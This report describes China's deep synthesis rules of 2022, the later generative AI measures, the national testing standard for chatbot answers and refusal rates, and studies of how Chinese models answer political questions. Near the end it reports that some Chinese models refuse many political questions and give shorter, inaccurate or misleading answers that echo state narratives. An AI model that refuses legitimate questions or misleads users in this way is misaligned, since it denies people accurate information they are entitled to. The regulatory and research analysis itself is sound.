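# China's 2022 Deep Synthesis Provisions and Their Value Requirements for Generative AI

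## How the rules were drafted, up to December 2022

The Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services (the Provisions) are a Chinese regulation for online services that use algorithms to generate or edit text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, wrote the draft and issued the Provisions in 2022 with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and the Ministry of Public Security. The Provisions have been in force since 10 January 2023. Services must check users' identities, review users' inputs and the outputs, and label synthetic content. They must also keep to the "correct political direction", so the regulation sets a political and moral standard as well as technical duties.

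In China, the national legislature passes laws, the State Council (the cabinet) issues administrative regulations, and ministries and agencies issue departmental rules, which rank below both. China Justice Observer, in *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis of Internet-based Information Service* (2022), classes the Provisions as a departmental rule. The official Chinese text, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定* (2022), shows their low rank. Article 1 cites three laws and an administrative regulation as the basis for the rules, Article 2 gives precedence to any law or administrative regulation that provides otherwise, and Article 22 leaves punishment to laws and administrative regulations.

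### From deepfakes to deep synthesis

A deepfake is a highly realistic image or sound made with AI. The word combines "deep learning" and "fake", and it spread in late 2017 from the username of a Reddit poster who put the faces of female celebrities onto performers in adult films. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) dates the wider Chinese debate to February 2019, when an internet user known as "Face Change Bro" replaced one actress's face with another's in a clip from a 1994 television series. The clip went viral, and within two days its maker withdrew it and apologized. Two months later, a subcommittee of the national legislature announced an amendment to the civil code against infringing people's likeness rights by "information technology fabrication". In August, a face-swapping app called Zao became the most-downloaded app in Apple's Chinese store within days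 and drew criticism over privacy and misinformation. The CAC issued its first rules on deepfakes that November.

Officials at that stage used the term 深度伪造, literally "deep forgery". Tencent, which owns WeChat, saw large commercial potential in AI-generated media and had reason to fear heavy regulation. In May 2020 its policy think tank, the Tencent Research Institute, argued that "deepfake" was an unscientific name for AI-generated content as a whole, and proposed "deep synthesis" (深度合成) instead. The term had never appeared in Chinese state media before. By January 2022 it was in the title of the CAC's draft, though it is unclear how the regulators came to adopt it. Sheehan suspects that Tencent's effort partly backfired. By listing the technology's many good uses, the think tank broadened the discussion well beyond face swaps, and the regulators' definition was just as broad, though they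 may have planned that anyway.

The Provisions define deep synthesis as the use of generative and synthesizing algorithms, such as deep learning and virtual reality, to make or edit online content. Article 23 gives six groups of examples: text, including question-and-answer dialogue; voices; other sound, such as music; faces and other biometric features in images and video; the non-biometric parts of images and video; and digital characters and virtual scenes. The definition therefore covers chatbots as well as face-swapping apps. The CAC had included question-and-answer dialogue in the draft's definition ten months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

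The regulators distinguished three roles. A provider is an organization or individual that offers a deep synthesis service. A technical supporter gives the provider technical support, such as a model. A user makes, copies, publishes or spreads information with the service. If a company licenses a model to the maker of a face-swapping app and a customer posts a video from the app, the company is the technical supporter, the app maker is the provider and the customer is the user.

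One aim in Article 1 is to carry forward the Core Socialist Values, twelve values that the Chinese Communist Party officially promotes: prosperity, democracy, civility, harmony, freedom, equality, justice, the rule of law, patriotism, dedication, integrity and friendship. Article 1 does not list or define the individual values. Article 4 contains the main value requirement, meaning a legal duty to follow stated political or moral values, in its phrase "correct political direction". Regulators gave this requirement a more testable form only in later rules.

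### The rules that came before

The CAC based most of the draft on three earlier sets of rules and took some of its wording directly from them.

The oldest precursor is the *网络音视频信息服务管理规定*, rules on online audio and video that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) issued with the culture ministry and the broadcasting regulator in November 2019. Article 4 required providers and users to uphold the correct political direction, public opinion orientation and value orientation. Article 4 of the Provisions repeats this phrase almost word for word, so the value requirement for generative AI came from media regulation. The 2019 rules also covered deepfakes. Anyone who used deep learning or virtual reality to make or spread "non-authentic" audio or video had to label it conspicuously, and neither providers nor users could use such techniques for fake news. A platform that found unlabeled material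 had to stop transmitting it until it was labeled.

An unnamed official said in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *国家互联网信息办公室有关负责人就《网络音视频信息服务管理规定》答记者问* (2019) that online video had 759 million users in China and already carried illegal content and violations of people's rights. The official said deepfakes concentrated and amplified these dangers and could threaten political security and social stability.

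A month later, the Cyberspace Administration of China issued the *网络信息内容生态治理规定* (2019), which covers all online content. It lists content that the state encourages (including promotion of the Core Socialist Values), illegal content, and "harmful" content that producers and platforms should resist. Only Article 23 concerns synthetic media. It bars people from using deep learning or virtual reality for activities that laws and administrative regulations already prohibit.

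The rules on recommendation algorithms, which four agencies signed on 31 December 2021, mainly govern systems that select and rank what people see online. DigiChina, a Stanford University project that translates Chinese technology policy, published an English version, *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022). Article 2 of the rules also covers generative and synthesizing algorithms. Services must label any unlabeled synthetic content they discover before passing it on, and they may not synthesize fake news. The rules also introduced algorithm filing (备案), which requires services able to influence public opinion or mobilize people to register their algorithms with the CAC.

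### The CAC's reasons for another set of rules

Companies that made or carried synthetic media therefore had many duties before the draft appeared. In a note to the draft, the CAC explained why it wanted more. DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Deep Synthesis Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2022) reproduces the note, in Chinese only, below the English text.

The note begins with instructions from the Party. The report of the 19th Party Congress had called for a comprehensive system of internet governance and a "clear" cyberspace, and a Party outline on building a society under the rule of law (2020–2025) had called for rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. The CAC added that it had to weigh security and development together and promote lawful, reasonable and effective use of the technology.

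The CAC then wrote that deep synthesis met users' needs and improved their experience, but that criminals were using it to spread illegal information, damage people's reputation and honor, and impersonate people for fraud. It said such acts harmed the public's immediate interests and could even endanger national security and social stability, so the state urgently needed to draw "bottom lines" and "red lines". These are stock phrases in Chinese policy for minimum standards and for limits that no one may cross. The CAC gave no figures or named cases, although the face-swapping scandals of 2019 were well known.

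The last reason, a legal one, was that earlier rules addressed synthetic media in scattered articles. The CAC wanted a single, workable text that set out where the technology was in use and what providers and users had to do.

The CAC had partly sought the Party instruction that it cited in 2022 as the first of these reasons. From 2017 to 2020, the agency made itself the chief regulator of both recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, and Sheehan counts their appearance in the Party outline, issued in December 2020, as a success for its efforts. The official account of the drafting describes visits to companies and universities and expert seminars, but it doesn't show how many people contribute to such a text. Over a hundred experts may advise on a single regulation, and some draft parts of it. The CAC's Bureau of Cyber Rule of Law, which appears to have led the work, would then have sent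 its version to the agency's other bureaus and to other ministries before the public saw it.

### From the draft to the final text

The CAC released the draft on 28 January 2022 and took comments until 28 February, according to Inside Privacy (2022), a blog of the law firm Covington.

Different people translated the draft and the final text into English, so some apparent changes between them are only differences in translation. Rogier Creemers translated the draft for DigiChina, while China Law Translate produced the usual English version of the final text, which is reproduced in AGORA's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022). For example, the Chinese is the same where DigiChina has "core Socialist value vision" and China Law Translate has "Core Socialist Values", and where, in Article 4, DigiChina has "value orientation" and China Law Translate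 has "values trends".

Both translations also contain errors. In Article 11 of the draft, DigiChina has providers "take the initiative" to conduct security assessments, where the Chinese requires them to do the assessments themselves. China Law Translate's errors in the final text matter more. Under its Article 10, reports of illegal content go to the telecommunications department instead of the cyberspace authorities. The second paragraph of its Article 19 appears to require every provider to file, but the Chinese covers only technical supporters.

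In the Chinese, the main differences are these:

| Point | Draft, January 2022 | Final text, November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical supporters | Count as providers, with all of a provider's duties | A separate category with fewer duties |
| Value requirement in Article 4 | Covers providers and users | Covers the provision of services; no mention of users |
| Prohibited uses in Article 6 | Examples include subversion, pornography and false information | New wording on harm to the national image and on fake news |
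| Conspicuous labels | Mandatory for five kinds of service | Mandatory for those services where they might confuse or mislead the public |
| Unlabeled content | Providers must stop transmitting it until it has a label | No such duty |
| Filing | All providers | Providers able to influence opinion or mobilize people, and technical supporters |
| Fine | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan in some cases | No amount; higher laws and regulations decide |

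Several of these changes reduced companies' obligations. Under the draft, a firm that only supplied a model would have had to verify users' identities and run a complaints portal, as if it operated the service itself. The final text limits technical supporters mostly to duties concerning training data, algorithm reviews, security assessments and filing. The new condition on labels requires someone to judge whether a given service might mislead the public.

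Dropping the fine and the duty to stop transmission mattered less than it might seem. The fine would have applied only where no law or administrative regulation set a penalty, and only if a company refused to correct a fault or the circumstances were serious. The draft did not list Article 4 among the articles that could trigger the fine, so a breach of the value requirement alone would not have triggered it. The duty to stop transmitting unlabeled content already existed in the 2019 audio and video rules and, in similar form, in the rules on recommendation algorithms. The Provisions repealed neither, and the regulators may have cut the duty because it was a duplicate.

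The ban on fake news added to Article 6 was already in both of those earlier sets of rules, and the draft had used the wider term "false information" where the final text has "fake news information". Harm to the national image was not mentioned in the draft, although the 2019 content rules had prohibited information that damaged the nation's "honor and interests". Article 6 gives it as an example of activities that laws and administrative regulations prohibit but does not define it, so its limits depend on other legislation. The final text also added the national image to Article 15, which requires a security assessment for tools that generate objects or scenes involving it.

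The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) adopted the final text at an office meeting on 3 November 2022, and the heads of the three issuing bodies signed it on 25 November. The regulators had therefore settled their wording on chatbots before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. The public first saw the finished rules on the evening of 11 December, the date on the CAC's web page, *Provisions on the In-depth Synthesis Management of Internet Information Services* (2022).

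## What the Provisions have required of services since January 2023

For example, a face-swapping app built on a licensed model might let a customer upload a photo of a face and a short video. The model puts the face into the video, and the customer can save the result or post it to a public feed inside the app. Under the Provisions, both the app maker (the provider) and the firm that supplies the model (the technical supporter) have duties to meet before the app launches.

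### Before launch

The first duty is a security assessment of the tool itself, which Article 15 requires for models, templates and other tools that generate or edit faces, voices or other biometric information. The same applies to tools for making objects or scenes that may involve national security, the national image or the public interest. A company can do the assessment itself or hire a professional body. The article covers both providers and technical supporters, and it has no exemption for an app maker whose supplier has already done an assessment. Providers and technical supporters must also review their algorithms periodically.

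Article 20 requires a second assessment, of the service's reach, when a provider launches a product, application or function with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". Article 19 also requires providers of such services to file with the CAC. The quoted phrase comes from earlier internet rules. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China seeks to regulate deep synthesis services and technology* (2023) lists what it covers: forums, blogs, chat rooms, short videos, livestreams, information sharing, mini-programs and similar services, plus anything else that gives the public a channel for opinions or can mobilize people for specific activities. The face-swapping app falls within this list because it has a public feed. If the app only saved clips to the customer's phone, the company would have a better argument that it need not file.

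According to *Deciphering the AIGC Compliance Blueprint (Part II)*, a guide by the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun, a company that buys deep synthesis technology and offers it to the public must file as a provider, whether or not its supplier has filed. A company that both supplies the technology and offers it to the public must file twice.

Filing has three steps. The company first describes itself and waits for the CAC to approve the entry by hand. It then describes the algorithm. Finally, a provider describes its products and their functions, while a technical supporter describes its plan for technical support. The Guangzhou city government's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引* lists four documents to prepare: a letter of commitment, a statement on how the company handles its responsibility for algorithm security, a self-assessment report and a text for the public. The self-assessment covers the algorithm's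 data, model and workflow, its risks and the company's controls. Providers must also explain how they govern content, mark output, correct rumors and protect users' rights, so the filing gives the CAC a written account of how the company plans to meet most of its other duties.

Once the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) has accepted the filing, the company must prominently display the filing number and a link to the public record. In August 2024 the CAC published a batch of 487 newly filed algorithms, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published Seventh CAC Domestic Deep Synthesis Service Algorithm Filing List*. On 9 November 2026 the CAC closed the old algorithm filing website and opened a single system for generative AI, algorithm, deep synthesis and blockchain filings.

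The English translation in AGORA makes the filing rules hard to follow because it obscures the link between the Provisions and the filing system they borrow. Besides appearing to make every provider file, its Article 19 omits the rules under which they file. The Chinese text cites the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, and a different translation in CYRILLA, a database of digital rights law, keeps the reference. AGORA's Article 23 also defines deep synthesis by "generative sequencing algorithms", where the Chinese has 生成合成类算法, "generative and synthesizing algorithms". This mistranslation hides the fact that the Chinese term is also the name of a category in the recommendation rules. An article in the Library of Congress' *China* (2023) quotes the same wording.

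The Chinese text is also ambiguous about which technical supporters must file. They must do so "with reference to" the paragraph on providers, but the text does not repeat the condition about public opinion. Han Kun's *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026), an overview by another Chinese law firm, applies the condition to technical supporters too, as do Rahmat Lim & Partners. On the more literal reading, every technical supporter has to file.

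App stores enforce much of this. Article 13 requires them to check an app's security assessment and filing, and to refuse, suspend or remove apps that break the rules. The recommendation rules give a company ten working days after launch to file. In practice it has to start much earlier, because the big stores review AI apps before listing them and, in Zhong Lun's experience, a filing can take more than two months.

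On 31 July 2023 the operator of a leading app store announced the removal of nearly 100 apps offering ChatGPT-related services. In an explanation quoted in Han Kun's *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (2023), the operator told developers to make sure they complied with the Provisions. It also said they needed a license from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The Provisions do not mention such a license, so the operator was either relying on other rules or requiring more than Article 13 does.

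### Identity checks and the objections to them

Article 9 requires app makers to verify each customer's identity at sign-up, using a mobile phone number, an identity card number, a unified social credit code (the registration number of a company or other organization) or the state's online identity service. A phone number is enough because Chinese mobile operators register numbers to named people.

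Article 9 gives providers a general duty to verify their users, but it prohibits only offering "information publication services" to users they have not verified. An app that lets an unverified visitor post a clip to the public feed breaks this prohibition. Letting the visitor make and save a clip does not, although it may still breach the general duty.

The state identity service was barely available when the Provisions took effect. China Media Project, a research group that follows Chinese media policy, dates its official launch to 27 June 2023. Rules for the service followed in July 2025. A year later, 40 million people held a digital identity, according to the Ministry of Public Security's *《国家网络身份认证公共服务管理办法》实施一周年* (2026). More than 530 apps, mini-programs and websites had connected to the service, which had made 280 million checks. The 40 million holders are a small share of China's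 more than one billion internet users.

Officials justify identity checks largely as a way to fight fraud, one of the dangers the CAC named in its note to the draft. If someone fakes a video of a man's daughter asking for money, the police can ask the app's operator who made it. The German Council on Foreign Relations (DGAP), a think tank, links the 2025 identity rules to scam syndicates on the border with Myanmar and says the new system allows targeted rechecks of suspicious accounts.

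Officials also say the state service improves privacy. The East is Read's *Beijing's online ID initiative ignites debate* points out that before the service existed, private companies had to check identities, and many collected identity data as a result. A user of the state service gives the app a token instead. Yangcheng Evening News' *什么是网号、网证？* (2026) explains that the platform may not then ask for identity details in plain text, unless a law or administrative regulation provides otherwise or the user agrees. If the platform doesn't need to keep the user's identity document details, the service sends it only the result of the check.

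Critics object that the state can still identify the user. Michael Caster of the free-speech organization ARTICLE 19, quoted in *China’s New Internet Law Raises Privacy Fears for 1 Billion Users* (2025) by Chinese Human Rights Defenders (CHRD), argues that anonymity gives people the privacy and security they need to hold and express opinions. He sees the online identity as a further step towards "silencing critical voices" in a country that already requires real names. CHRD and ARTICLE 19's *China’s Draft Internet ID Measure Threatens to Tighten Online Censorship* (2025) adds that the measure would hinder the work of human rights defenders.

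Another objection is that the data could leak. In 2022 hackers stole a huge store of personal data that the Shanghai police had left exposed online, and Biometric Update, a trade news site, reports doubts that the police can protect a central store of identity data. Accounts of public opinion differ. The government received more than 17,000 comments on the draft identity rules and reported support for their aim of protecting personal information, while the analyst Nunlist told Biometric Update that the public's apprehension showed how much Chinese people cared about privacy.

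Most of these objections concern the state service, which is voluntary and only one of the four methods in Article 9. But the argument about anonymity applies to all four, since each leads back to a real person or a registered organization. A user who chooses a phone number over the state service changes which company or agency holds the data, but is still not anonymous. The official privacy claim and the critics' complaint can both be true, because with the state service the app learns less about its customers and the state is in a better position to follow them from one app to the next.

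The fraud argument is sound within limits. A verified account gives the police a lead, and some offenders will be careless enough to use their own. Organized gangs are harder to catch because they can use accounts in other people's names. The Ministry of Public Security concedes this when it promotes the state service as a remedy for accounts used by someone other than the registered holder. In July 2026, the CAC released a draft revision of the main regulation on internet services that would require services to recheck account information over time, according to CCTV News' *涉网络AI、未成年人保护等 新管理办法草案征求意见* (2026). That might catch more borrowed accounts, but a gang that runs a model on its own computer would not face any check.

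The identity requirement burdens every user, and the Provisions do not reserve the data for fraud cases. Article 21 requires providers to give inspectors the data and technical support they need. The police could use the records to find someone who put an official's face into a satirical video as easily as to find a swindler. If fraud were the only concern, the rule could be narrower, for instance by limiting the use of the records to investigations of fraud and impersonation.

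### From upload to finished clip

If a customer uploads a photo to an app that can edit faces or voices, Article 14 requires the provider and the technical supporter to prompt the customer to tell the person in the photo and obtain that person's separate consent. Separate consent means consent to this particular use, which a person cannot give merely by accepting general terms and conditions. The term comes from China's data protection law. China Law & Practice's *Provisions for the Administration of Deep Synthesis* (2023) translates it as "separate consent", while AGORA's translation, "independent consent", obscures the link to that law.

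Once the app maker has shown the customer the notice about consent, Article 14 does not require it to see proof of consent or to contact the person in the photo, so a customer who ignores the notice can carry on. The article protects people mainly by making it hard for the customer to claim ignorance later. Article 14 also requires both companies to secure their training data and, if the data contains personal information, to follow the rules on handling it.

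Article 10 requires the app maker to review both the customer's upload and the finished clip, by technical means or by hand, even if the customer never publishes the clip. It must also keep a library of features for recognizing illegal and "negative" information, with standards and procedures for adding to it. The article does not specify the features, but in a face-swapping app they might include digital fingerprints of banned footage or the faces of political leaders. "Negative" translates the same Chinese term as "harmful" in the 2019 content rules, and means material that is undesirable but not necessarily illegal.

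An app maker that finds such material must deal with it, keep records and report it to the cyberspace authorities and other relevant departments. A company that relied on the mistranslation in AGORA might report to the wrong regulator. The app maker must also act against the customer, with measures ranging from a warning to closing the account.

Article 11 requires companies that discover false information made with their services to take steps to refute it, keep records and report to the cyberspace authorities. For example, if a customer makes a fake clip of a bank's president announcing that the bank has failed, the app maker must do all three even if it deletes the clip. The Provisions do not define "false information" or explain how a company should establish the truth, which is easy for the bank's failure but harder for a contested political event. Article 12 requires companies to provide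 an appeals channel for customers who think they have been treated unfairly, and to publish the procedure and time limits.

The finished clip carries up to two marks. Article 16 requires a technical mark on everything the service generates or edits, in a form that does not interfere with use, and the provider must keep logs. Article 17 adds a conspicuous label where the service might confuse or mislead the public. It covers five kinds of service:

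- text services that simulate a person, such as chatbots and writing assistants
- synthetic or imitated voices, and edits that significantly change the identifying features of a voice
- generated, swapped or manipulated faces and poses, and edits that significantly change someone's identifying features
- realistic immersive scenes
- other services that generate or significantly alter content

The face-swapping app belongs to the third kind, and a convincing swap can clearly mislead people. The label must appear in a "reasonable" place on the clip. Providers of services outside the five kinds need only offer a labeling function and tell users about it, but the last kind is so broad that few services fall outside. The 2025 Labeling Measures set formats for both marks, called visible and hidden labels.

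Article 18 bars any organization or individual from using technical means to delete, alter or conceal either mark. The ban covers a customer who crops out the label or a stranger who downloads the clip and strips the technical mark from the file.

### The same articles applied to a chatbot

If the company replaces face-swapping with a text chatbot on a licensed model, two duties largely no longer apply. The chatbot needs no prompt about separate consent because it does not edit anyone's face or voice. It also does not need the Article 15 assessment for biometric tools unless the company adds a synthetic voice. The rest of Article 15's list refers to "special objects" and "scenes", which suggests images more than text.

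The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) has accepted chatbots for filing under the Provisions, although a private conversation with a machine is not much like a forum or a livestream. Its January 2024 list included algorithms for generating dialogue, as Digital Policy Alert recorded. Since August 2023, the Interim Measures have also required generative AI services with public opinion properties to undergo a security assessment and file. By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed that filing, according to the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). A chatbot that calls another company's filed model follows a lighter procedure, registering with the local cyberspace office, as 955 apps and functions had done by the same date. It must show users the model's name and its filing or registration number.

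The ban in Article 9 has little effect on a chatbot that answers only in a private window, because the user publishes nothing there. The ban applies once the company adds a button for posting conversations to a public page. The general duty to verify users applies either way, and it is more intrusive for a chatbot than for the face-swapping app because people ask chatbots about their health, debts and politics. The company must review and log those questions while knowing who asked them.

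Content review also works differently for chatbots than for face-swapping apps. A face-swapping app alters material that users upload, so its provider can block much of the forbidden content at that point. A chatbot can give a forbidden answer to a harmless question, so its provider has to control what the model writes as well as what the user asks. A list of banned words will miss objectionable answers written in ordinary words.

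The rumor-correction duty in Article 11 fits chatbots less well. It applies when a provider discovers that someone has used its service to make or spread false information. It is unclear whether that includes a model's own mistake, which perhaps only one user ever sees.

The labeling rule has a similar problem. Article 17 requires labels for five groups of services, and chatbots are in the first, but a user who opens an app with "AI" in its name is unlikely to mistake it for a person. The risk of confusion arises when the user copies the answer into an email or a social media post. A technical mark in a file is little help then, because it isn't copied with the text.

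### Penalties

The Provisions set no fines for neglecting these duties, because Article 22 leaves punishment to other legislation. To punish the face-swapping company for a missing label, the regulators therefore need a rule elsewhere that sets a penalty. When they acted over missing labels in April 2026, they cited the Cybersecurity Law, the Interim Measures and the Labeling Measures, according to GMT8 Press' *The Cyberspace Administration has lawfully dealt with websites and platforms* (2026). Article 22 also calls for heavier punishment where the consequences are serious. The police can impose their own penalties for breaches of public order, and crimes go to the courts.

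If regulators find a large security risk, Article 21 lets them order a service to stop updating information or registering new users until it has fixed the problem. For a young app that depends on growth, a month without new users could cost more than the draft's maximum fine of 100,000 yuan.

The July 2026 draft revision of the Measures on the Administration of Internet Information Services could expand the rules that Article 22 refers to. The current Measures date from 2000 and are one of the legal bases that Article 1 cites. The draft has 94 articles. A summary from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) describes a section on AI services that includes a duty to label synthetic content. The summary also describes a blacklist for serious offenders, whom regulators could bar from providing internet services, according to CCTV News. The CAC took comments on the draft until 2 August.

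## From "correct political direction" to tests of model answers, 2023 to 2026

Article 4 of the Provisions, a single sentence, requires anyone who provides deep synthesis services to obey the law, respect social morality and ethics, and uphold the correct political direction (政治方向), public opinion orientation (舆论导向) and value orientation (价值取向). It ends with the aim that services develop 向上向善, roughly "upward and toward the good".

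The three phrases come from the Party's vocabulary for managing the press. "Political direction" means support for the Party's leadership and its current line. "Public opinion orientation" refers to where news coverage steers the public, and Party leaders made it a central demand after the Tiananmen protests of 1989, for which they partly blamed the newspapers. "Value orientation" is the loosest phrase and covers morals, taste and patriotism. The CAC's 2017 rules on online news required a correct opinion orientation, and the 2019 audio and video rules included all three phrases. Editors at Chinese news outlets can work with such phrases because propaganda officials regularly tell them how to handle particular stories, but a chatbot's developer has to apply the phrases in advance to every question a user might type.

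Article 6 is more concrete than Article 4. A breach is easier to identify and can consist of a single clip. The article bars everyone, not only companies, from using deep synthesis for information or activities that laws and administrative regulations prohibit, such as endangering national security or disturbing economic and social order. It also bans fake news and requires anyone who reposts news made with deep synthesis to take it from officially recognized source outlets.

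Article 4 leaves open much of how an AI system ought to behave. It applies to the provision of a service, not to the model, so a company could try to comply by training the model, filtering its answers, or keeping its chatbot away from politics. The article does not define "correct", includes no test, and gives no order of priority for values that conflict.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how many people died in the famine that followed the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's campaign of forced industrialization and collective farming. Historians' estimates run from about 15 million to 45 million. The chatbot could give that range and explain the disagreement, paraphrase the 1981 resolution in which the Party admitted that errors in the campaign contributed to serious losses for the country and the people, or refuse to answer. The full answer would be consistent with integrity, one of the Core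 Socialist Values, but an official concerned with opinion orientation might regard the same figures as an attack on the Party. A company that can't tell which view will prevail has good reason to be cautious, since regulators are more likely to punish it for giving a wrong answer than for refusing.

### The Interim Measures

After the success of ChatGPT, Chinese companies rushed to launch their own chatbots, and the CAC wrote rules specifically for generative AI. It published a draft on 11 April 2023, which Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023) translated as *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. The draft moved the value requirement from the service to its output, so that generated content should "embody" (体现) the Core Socialist Values. Taken literally, this would apply to recipes and computer code as well as political essays.

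The CAC and six other agencies dropped that wording from the final Interim Measures, which took effect on 15 August 2023. In the translation in Sidley's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), Article 4 requires the "provision and use" of services to adhere to the Core Socialist Values. The duty therefore falls on people again, now including users, whom Article 4 of the Provisions leaves out. The same paragraph of the Measures lists forbidden content, starting with incitement to subvert state power and overthrow the socialist system.

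Other changes made the rules easier to meet. According to The Decoder's *China demands public generative AI conform to core values of socialism*, the final text requires companies to take effective measures towards goals that the draft had expected them always to achieve. It requires a security review only for services open to the public, and it drops the draft's fines of up to 100,000 yuan. So a laboratory can study a model that gives forbidden answers, as long as it doesn't offer the model to the public in China.

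### How the standards test a model

Neither set of rules explained how a company could show that its chatbot complied. National Technical Committee 260 (TC260), which writes China's cybersecurity standards, supplied a method in its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), numbered TC260-003. The document lists 31 risks and sets pass marks for a model's answers. Companies were to submit the results when they filed a service with the CAC. In November 2025 a national standard took effect, GB/T 45654-2025, published in English as the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). It largely repeats the 2024 document but has a higher status, as ChinaTalk's *China's GenAI Content Security Standard* explains. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, which take the test themselves, helped to draft the standard, along with state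 bodies such as a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

Both documents sort the 31 risks into five groups:

| Group | Number of risks | Examples | Minimum test questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of the Core Socialist Values | 8 | Subversion, harm to the national image, separatism, pornography, false and harmful information | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, age, health | 50 |
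| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, disclosure of trade secrets | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, invasion of privacy, harm to health | 20 |
| Failures in specialized services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or unhelpful answers in medicine or finance | 20 |

The first group mentions the Core Socialist Values in its name but lists eight kinds of forbidden content instead of defining the values. Most of the eight are familiar from older censorship rules. A model can therefore pass without expressing any of the twelve values. One clause in the 2024 document went a little further, requiring companies to check users' inputs in every conversation so as to guide the model towards "positive" content.

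A company must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it at least once a month. The minimums in the table account for 1,130 of them (17 risks with 50 questions each and 14 with 20), so the company decides what the other 870 are about. It also writes its own procedures for judging whether an answer contains a risk.

Two more banks, of at least 500 questions each, test refusals. One contains questions that the model should refuse, with at least 20 for each of the 17 risks in the first two groups. The other contains questions that the model should answer. These questions must cover China's political system, beliefs, image, culture, customs, ethnic groups, geography, history and heroic martyrs, as well as gender, age, occupation and health. Because they include politics and history, a chatbot can't pass by refusing all questions about China.

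A company testing a new chatbot with the smallest samples allowed might draw 1,000 questions from the main bank. If its staff find at least one of the 31 risks in 70 of the answers, the pass rate is 93%, above the required 90%. The company then checks the answers to another 1,000 questions with keyword filters and a classifier, a model that sorts content into categories. If these flag 85 answers, the pass rate is 91.5%.

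For the refusal test, the company draws 300 questions from each of the two smaller banks. The chatbot must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, which is 285, and it refuses 288. It may refuse no more than 5% of the questions it should answer, which is 15, but it refuses 18 and so fails the assessment. If the company retrains the chatbot to refuse less often, it must answer at least three more of the ordinary questions while still refusing at least 285 of the forbidden ones.

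Without the cap on refusals, a chatbot that refused every question would get top marks, because refusals rarely contain forbidden content.

The 90% threshold applies to the whole sample, and a copyright violation counts as much as a call to overthrow the government. If 50 of the 2,000 questions in the main bank concern subversion, a random sample of 1,000 will include about 25 of them. A chatbot that failed all 25 would lose only 2.5 percentage points. Regulators would be unlikely to accept such a chatbot, and they can run their own tests. The standard gives companies the test that Article 4 lacks, but it does not settle which value takes priority when values conflict.

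The standard favors answering the famine question, because models should refuse only questions that are obviously extreme or that obviously try to elicit illegal or "unhealthy" content, and a question about a death toll is neither. The company then has to judge the answer against the 31 risks, and an estimate of 45 million deaths might count as harm to the national image. A short, vague reply about a difficult period would pass both tests.

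GB/T 45654-2025 is a recommended standard, as the "T" in its number indicates, so a company does not break the law merely by departing from it. The two refusal thresholds appear only in an appendix of reference methods, while the 90% pass mark is in the main text. But the standard's introduction lists filing as one of its uses, so a company that needs a filing number has a strong reason to follow it. *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, says it is nonetheless unclear how far companies will follow the standards while rushing to develop new models.

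### How Chinese models answer political questions

In *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* (2026), the political scientists Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each, to four Chinese models (BaiChuan, ChatGLM, Ernie Bot and DeepSeek) and five American ones from the GPT and Llama families. DeepSeek refused 36% of the questions and Ernie Bot 32%, while the GPT and Llama models refused fewer than 3%. When the Chinese models answered, their replies were shorter and more often inaccurate. The Chinese models also showed more signs of censorship than the American models when asked in English.

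Pan and Xu measured these refusal rates on questions about sensitive subjects they had chosen, not on the Chinese standard's own test. A company might put many of those questions on its list of questions a model should refuse. A model could therefore refuse a third of the 145 questions and still stay under the 5% cap on refusals, which applies to the company's separate list of questions the model should answer.

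Users can see when a model refuses to answer, but misleading answers are harder to notice. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested for these in its *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (2025), which compared three DeepSeek models with four from OpenAI and Anthropic. It found that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. The center belongs to a government that treats Chinese AI as a rival, and the result depends on its judgment of which narratives are misleading. Still, the result is consistent with the inaccurate answers that Pan and Xu found.

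Neither study can show how much of this the Provisions caused, because both compare models from different countries rather than models from before and after January 2023. DeepSeek, founded in July 2023, has no earlier models to compare. Chinese companies also had to follow the 2019 content rules before the Provisions, and the Interim Measures have covered the same chatbots since August 2023.

Training data is another possible cause. Much Chinese text online has already been censored, so a model may have seen little about a forbidden event. The standards add to this effect by barring companies from using a source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or unhealthy, and the 2024 document also rules out any information that the state has blocked. Fear of punishment may also lead companies to make their models refuse more than any rule requires. To isolate the effect of the Provisions, a researcher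 would need versions of one company's model from before and after them, with similar training data. Even then, the older censorship rules would have shaped both versions.

### The dispute over state-set values

Critics can object that the value requirement is vague. If no one has defined the correct political direction, a company can't know beforehand whether it complies, and officials can decide afterwards. The standards reduce this problem by listing risks and setting pass marks. But neither the standard nor Article 6 defines "harming the national image", and the last of the eight political risks covers any other content that laws and regulations prohibit. ChinaTalk also warns that the standard's wording can be confusing and leaves room for interpretation. Even with exact thresholds, two graders could reach different counts from the same answers.

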